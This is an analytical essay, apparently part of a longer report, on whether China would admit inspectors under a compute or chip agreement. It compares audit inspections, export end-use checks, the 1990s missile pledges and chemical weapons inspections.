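Two weeks before the signing, five state-owned companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange: PetroChina, Sinopec, a separate Sinopec subsidiary in Shanghai, China Life Insurance and the aluminium producer Chalco (*Five Chinese state-owned companies, under scrutiny in US, will delist from NYSE*). The South China Morning Post's *China Life Insurance, PetroChina and Sinopec to delist from NYSE* reports that the companies blamed low trading volumes, high costs and regulatory issues, and that a spokesman for the Chinese regulator called it normal for companies to list and delist. Two state airlines, China Eastern and China Southern, left the following year. Beijing was pressing state firms to return home, according to the South China Morning Post's *Value of Chinese businesses listed on US stock exchanges dropped significantly*.

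A document published by the office of Senator Rick Scott, a Republican critic of the agreement, says that many state-owned enterprises left in 2022 to avoid scrutiny of their audits. The timing makes that plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Inspectors look at audits from earlier years, which leaving does not erase, and the board says its inspections that autumn covered large state-owned enterprises.

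If China took the same approach to compute, it would move its most sensitive work out of the buildings covered by an agreement and then open those buildings to inspectors. The United States could accept a closed military data centre elsewhere if it only wanted to know that the chips it sold to Alibaba were still at Alibaba, but not if the agreement was meant to limit China's total compute.

### Four years of access

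The American board has continued its inspections and used them to punish auditors. In July 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over its work for three companies, including Luckin, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). In October 2026 the board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit by a head of the board. He watched his inspectors work in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), so the Americans no longer have to do all their inspection work from Hong Kong. He also met the chairman of China's securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance in Beijing.

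China kept allowing these inspections through four years of tightening chip controls. The first big chip rule came out on 7 October 2022, midway through the board staff's nine weeks in Hong Kong. China could easily have retaliated by withholding the second batch of documents, but it delivered them on schedule. If chip denial made China refuse inspection in general, these inspections should have been among the first affected.

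The United States has been a less steady partner. In a February 2025 memorandum, the president told the SEC and the board to reconsider whether companies covered by the 2020 law met adequate auditing standards (Baker McKenzie, *Trump Administration's America First Investment Policy*). That May, 23 state officials wrote to the SEC about delisting Chinese companies (Utah State Treasurer, *Letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins from 23 State Officials*, 2025). In July, Senator Rick Scott and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in a letter that the agreement lets the Chinese government withhold some kinds of information (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025). In February 2026, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that the board's new members would examine whether its access was robust and look into suspicions that China was gaming the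 agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026).

Even so, the reward has lasted. In March 2025 American exchanges listed 286 Chinese companies worth $1.1 trillion, 21 more companies than at the start of 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chinese Companies Listed on Major U.S. Stock Exchanges* (2025). The law's design probably helped. Pauly warns that putting a punishment into law can make relief hard to deliver, but this law made relief automatic. A ban required findings of obstruction in consecutive years, and once the board found that it had access, the count stopped without a presidential decision or another vote. China only had to trust an accounting regulator to apply three published tests fairly.

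### Sixty days to open the door

The US Commerce Department needs the Chinese commerce ministry's help to carry out end-use checks on buyers of controlled goods in China, and the ministry can stop a visit by not arranging it. On 7 October 2022, the day it issued the first chip rule, the department set time limits on such delays.

If a foreign government's inaction delayed a check on a buyer for 60 days, the US Commerce Department would generally start adding the buyer to its Unverified List, which removes licence exemptions and adds paperwork. After another 60 days, the buyer would go onto the Entity List. Suppliers would then need a licence to sell it almost anything American, and often could not get one. A notice in the Federal Register (2022) made a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" a ground for adding a buyer to the Entity List. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement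 at the department, said the aim was to prevent the diversion of American technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022).

The department added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List that day, including YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, and removed nine. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* notes that the second 60-day period started immediately for companies already on the list. They therefore had until early December.

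China let the US Commerce Department's checks go ahead. In December 2022 the department removed 27 parties, most of them Chinese, from its Unverified List after verifying them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. It removed another 27, all Chinese, in August 2023, days before the US commerce secretary visited Beijing, and China's commerce ministry welcomed the decision. Russia did not cooperate, and the department moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List in December 2022.

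The department also added YMTC to the Entity List that December. Its stated reason was the risk that YMTC would pass American technology to Huawei and the surveillance company Hikvision, so the listing was not simply a penalty for a blocked visit. The reason may not have mattered much to YMTC. A company that cooperates with a check could be cleared of one suspicion and still be punished for another, which is a small example of the assurance problem.

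On 7 October, the same US department issued a chip rule that China could do nothing to lift and a set of deadlines that China could meet by arranging some visits. China condemned the rule and arranged the visits. This comes close to a natural experiment, and it suggests that how Washington frames the pressure matters more than whether it applies any. However, arranging visits was also a much smaller demand than giving up China's ambitions in chips.

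It is harder to judge how well the cooperation has lasted, because public figures on checks in China are scarce after 2023. The threat also works only on companies that buy American goods and want to keep buying them. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and its manufacturer SMIC since 2020, so the two Chinese companies whose chips an inspector would most want to count have little left to fear from the threat.

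### Satellites for missile promises

The United States has previously made China's access to technology depend on its conduct. American satellite makers wanted to launch on Chinese rockets, which were cheap, and China wanted the business. Washington wanted China to stop selling missiles and missile parts to Pakistan and Iran. Its standard was the Missile Technology Control Regime, an understanding among exporters to restrict such sales, which China had not joined.

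In June 1991 the Bush administration imposed sanctions over missile sales to Pakistan and blocked exports of satellites and high-speed computers to China. China promised in writing to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the sanctions ended in March 1992. The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions in August 1993, again over Pakistan, and lifted them in 1994 after another Chinese promise. In 1998 China agreed not to transfer whole missile systems, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

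China made its most explicit promise on 21 November 2000, when it pledged not to export the missile parts and technology that the regime restricts. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) explains that, in return, Washington resumed work on licences for satellite launches and waived sanctions on China for past sales. The Pakistani and Iranian buyers still faced sanctions.

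Nobody would check whether China kept its promise, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. *Turning a blind eye to Chinese proliferation*, a 2000 opinion article in The Japan Times, points out that the State Department's spokesman acknowledged the lack of checks. It adds that the foreign ministry had made the promise, but the companies that built the missiles answered to the defence establishment. Less than a year after the promise, in September 2001, the United States accused a Chinese company of supplying Pakistan's missile programme, imposed sanctions and stopped the satellite licences again. China denied the charge. There was no agreed procedure for examining it, so China could not clear its name, and the United States could not prove its case in public without revealing how it knew.

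The standard history of this change in China's behaviour is *Reluctant Restraint*, by Evan Medeiros, an American specialist on Chinese foreign policy. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, the book argues that US diplomacy played a significant and lasting part in turning China from a critic of the rules against spreading nuclear weapons and missiles into a supporter, though with some reservations. China published its own controls on missile exports in 2002. The change took two decades, and the diplomacy worked partly by bringing China to recognise that the spread of these weapons was dangerous.

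This history supports the leverage view on pledges, but offers much less support on inspection. The United States withheld technology that China wanted, and China made concessions several times, but none of the deals included inspections. This doesn't show that China would have refused them, because Washington settled for a promise each time.

Like the chip controls, the missile deals involved access that the United States had already taken away, whereas in the 2022 audit case China was protecting access it still had. To regain access in 1992, 1994 and 2000, China offered promises that were easy to make and hard to check.

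### Inspectors who come without a threat

China regularly accepts foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined as an original member when the ban took effect in 1997. Members declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and an international body sends inspectors to some of them. China has one of the world's largest chemical industries and has received hundreds of these visits, mostly to ordinary commercial plants. It also declared sites from a past weapons programme and let inspectors confirm that it had destroyed or converted them.

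China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention without any American threat, but it had other reasons to join. Members may trade some of the listed chemicals only with one another, so staying out would have hurt China's industry. The convention also requires Japan to clear up the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. Every member has the same duties, including the United States, whose plants are visited by the same inspectors.

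Export restrictions and inspections also coexist in chemical weapons control. Since 1985, the Australia Group, made up of mostly Western exporters, has restricted sales of chemicals and equipment that could help make weapons. China has never belonged to the group and long criticised it as discriminatory, but it still joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and admitted the inspectors. Unlike the chip controls, the group's rules were not mainly aimed at China, and the inspectors reported to an international body that did not write those rules.

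China has never had to accept a *challenge inspection*, the convention's most demanding measure. Any member can demand such a visit, at short notice, to a place that another member has not declared, but no member ever has. The United States has weakened the rules with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and bars samples from leaving the country. China has therefore shown only that it will accept routine visits to declared sites, and a search for chips in undeclared buildings would need something like a challenge inspection.

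### What China says about transparency

Chinese officials have long held that some states owe more openness than others. They say that a state's intentions, such as China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, matter more than how many weapons it has, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should disclose and reduce them first. When the Trump administration pressed China to join nuclear talks with Russia in 2020, a senior Chinese arms-control official said China would gladly take part once the United States cut its arsenal to China's level.

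The usual explanation is that a weaker state protects itself by keeping its rival uncertain. In McGuire's reading, Chinese strategists see arms control as a contest between great powers, which leads to much the same expectation. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability* adds that China has traditionally wanted to build trust from the top down. Chinese experts would like the United States to acknowledge first that neither country can escape the other's nuclear retaliation, which Washington has been reluctant to do. American missile defence made the issue worse, and Medeiros (2001) was already calling it one of the central security disputes between the two countries.

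In the mid-1990s negotiations on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, the United States wanted members to be able to use evidence from its satellites and other intelligence when deciding whether to inspect a suspected test site. China objected that only a few rich countries had such means and could misuse them. It wanted inspections to be based on data from a shared network of sensors. The final text allows both kinds of evidence, but an inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council. China signed the treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it.

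If China argued the same way about compute, it would object to American analysts picking a suspicious building from satellite images and sending inspectors there. It would probably prefer an international body that chose sites by a fixed rule. It might also insist that the United States, which has far more compute, accept limits or inspections first.

These cases all predate the chip controls. China does not always accept inspections by an international body, either. In July 2021 the World Health Organization proposed a second phase of research into the origins of Covid-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected it. Nobody was withholding anything from China in that case, but many governments were suspicious of it, and the audits could only have embarrassed China or left its position unchanged.

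### Who does the inspecting

Two American delegations that went to China in 2026 were received very differently. Logothetis met the head of China's securities regulator and watched his inspectors read company files. The other delegation, which went in July, was from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission advises Congress and often recommends tighter controls on technology. Its delegation could not get many of the meetings it wanted, including with some leading technology companies, which the commission's vice-chairman called a data point in itself.

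The likely reason, according to an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, is that anything a company told the commission could appear in the commission's annual report and become grounds for the next round of restrictions. The analyst is cited in *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Guancha that draws on the South China Morning Post. Another analyst said Beijing saw the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder.

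The audit board is also American, and Chinese officials would not consider it neutral, but its job is narrow. American law makes what it learns in inspections confidential and limits which agencies can see it, and a bad report usually means trouble for an accounting firm. Chinese officials can therefore predict fairly well what the board will do with a file.

End-use checks fit this pattern less neatly, because the department that conducts them also writes the chip controls. China still allowed them when the alternative was the Entity List. But inspectors could learn only a limited amount, because they visited a named buyer to look at particular goods, at a time the Chinese ministry had arranged.

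### How a compute agreement would compare

| | Audit inspections, 2022– | End-use checks, 2022–23 | Missile pledges, 1992–2000 | Chemical inspections, 1997– |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What China stood to lose | American stock listings | American supplies for particular companies | Satellite launches and other technology, already withheld | Trade in some chemicals, and a say in the rules |
| Could China end the threat by a stated act? | Yes, under three published tests | Yes, by allowing the visit | Partly, by a promise that Washington would judge | Yes, by joining |
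| Military matters exposed | Few, and some state firms left | Some, at single sites | None, since nobody inspected | Few, mostly at commercial plants |
| Same duties for all? | Same for all foreign auditors | American rules for all buyers | No | Yes |
| Who checked | American audit regulator, with Chinese officials present | US Commerce Department, by arrangement with China | American intelligence, from outside | International inspectors |
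| What China did | Admitted inspectors | Allowed the checks | Made promises, which the US said it broke | Admits routine inspections |

A deal limited to imported chips would closely resemble the first two columns. The United States could license a particular chip to data centres that admitted inspectors, publish the tests the centres had to pass, and renew their licences for as long as they passed. The inspectors would see mostly commercial sites, and China would probably keep its army's work elsewhere. Given the record of 2022, resentment at the other controls would not necessarily lead Beijing to refuse such a deal.

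But China would have less at stake with chips than in the audit case, since its government has been turning away H200s that it could have bought. In the audit case, the listings were worth a lot to China, the promise looked reliable and the papers revealed little. For chips, an American negotiator would have to offer something better than the H200 and publish conditions for it, and Washington has done neither. The restrictions that Congress was considering in early December 2026 would ban sales of the best chips for a period of time rather than until China met a condition.

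Inspecting a whole country's compute would require inspectors from outside the Commerce Department, and the nearest model is the Chemical Weapons Convention. It gives all members equal duties, sets fixed rules for choosing sites, and has an inspectorate that reports to every member. China accepted those terms while Western governments were also restricting exports in the chemical industry. Applied to compute, the same terms would require American data centres to open to inspectors as well, which the White House rejects. Inspectors would also learn much more about a country's military strength from the data centres that would run its AI than from a chemical plant that makes solvents.

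None of the four cases involved anything like the plants that make Huawei's chips. Those plants are few and matter to the armed forces, and American officials are trying to identify the parts and materials they depend on. The companies that run them are already cut off from most of what the United States could threaten to withhold, so the kind of deadline that led China to allow inspections in 2022 would put almost no pressure on them. Washington would have to offer them something, such as spare parts or better machines, which would help build the industry it has spent four years trying to hold back.
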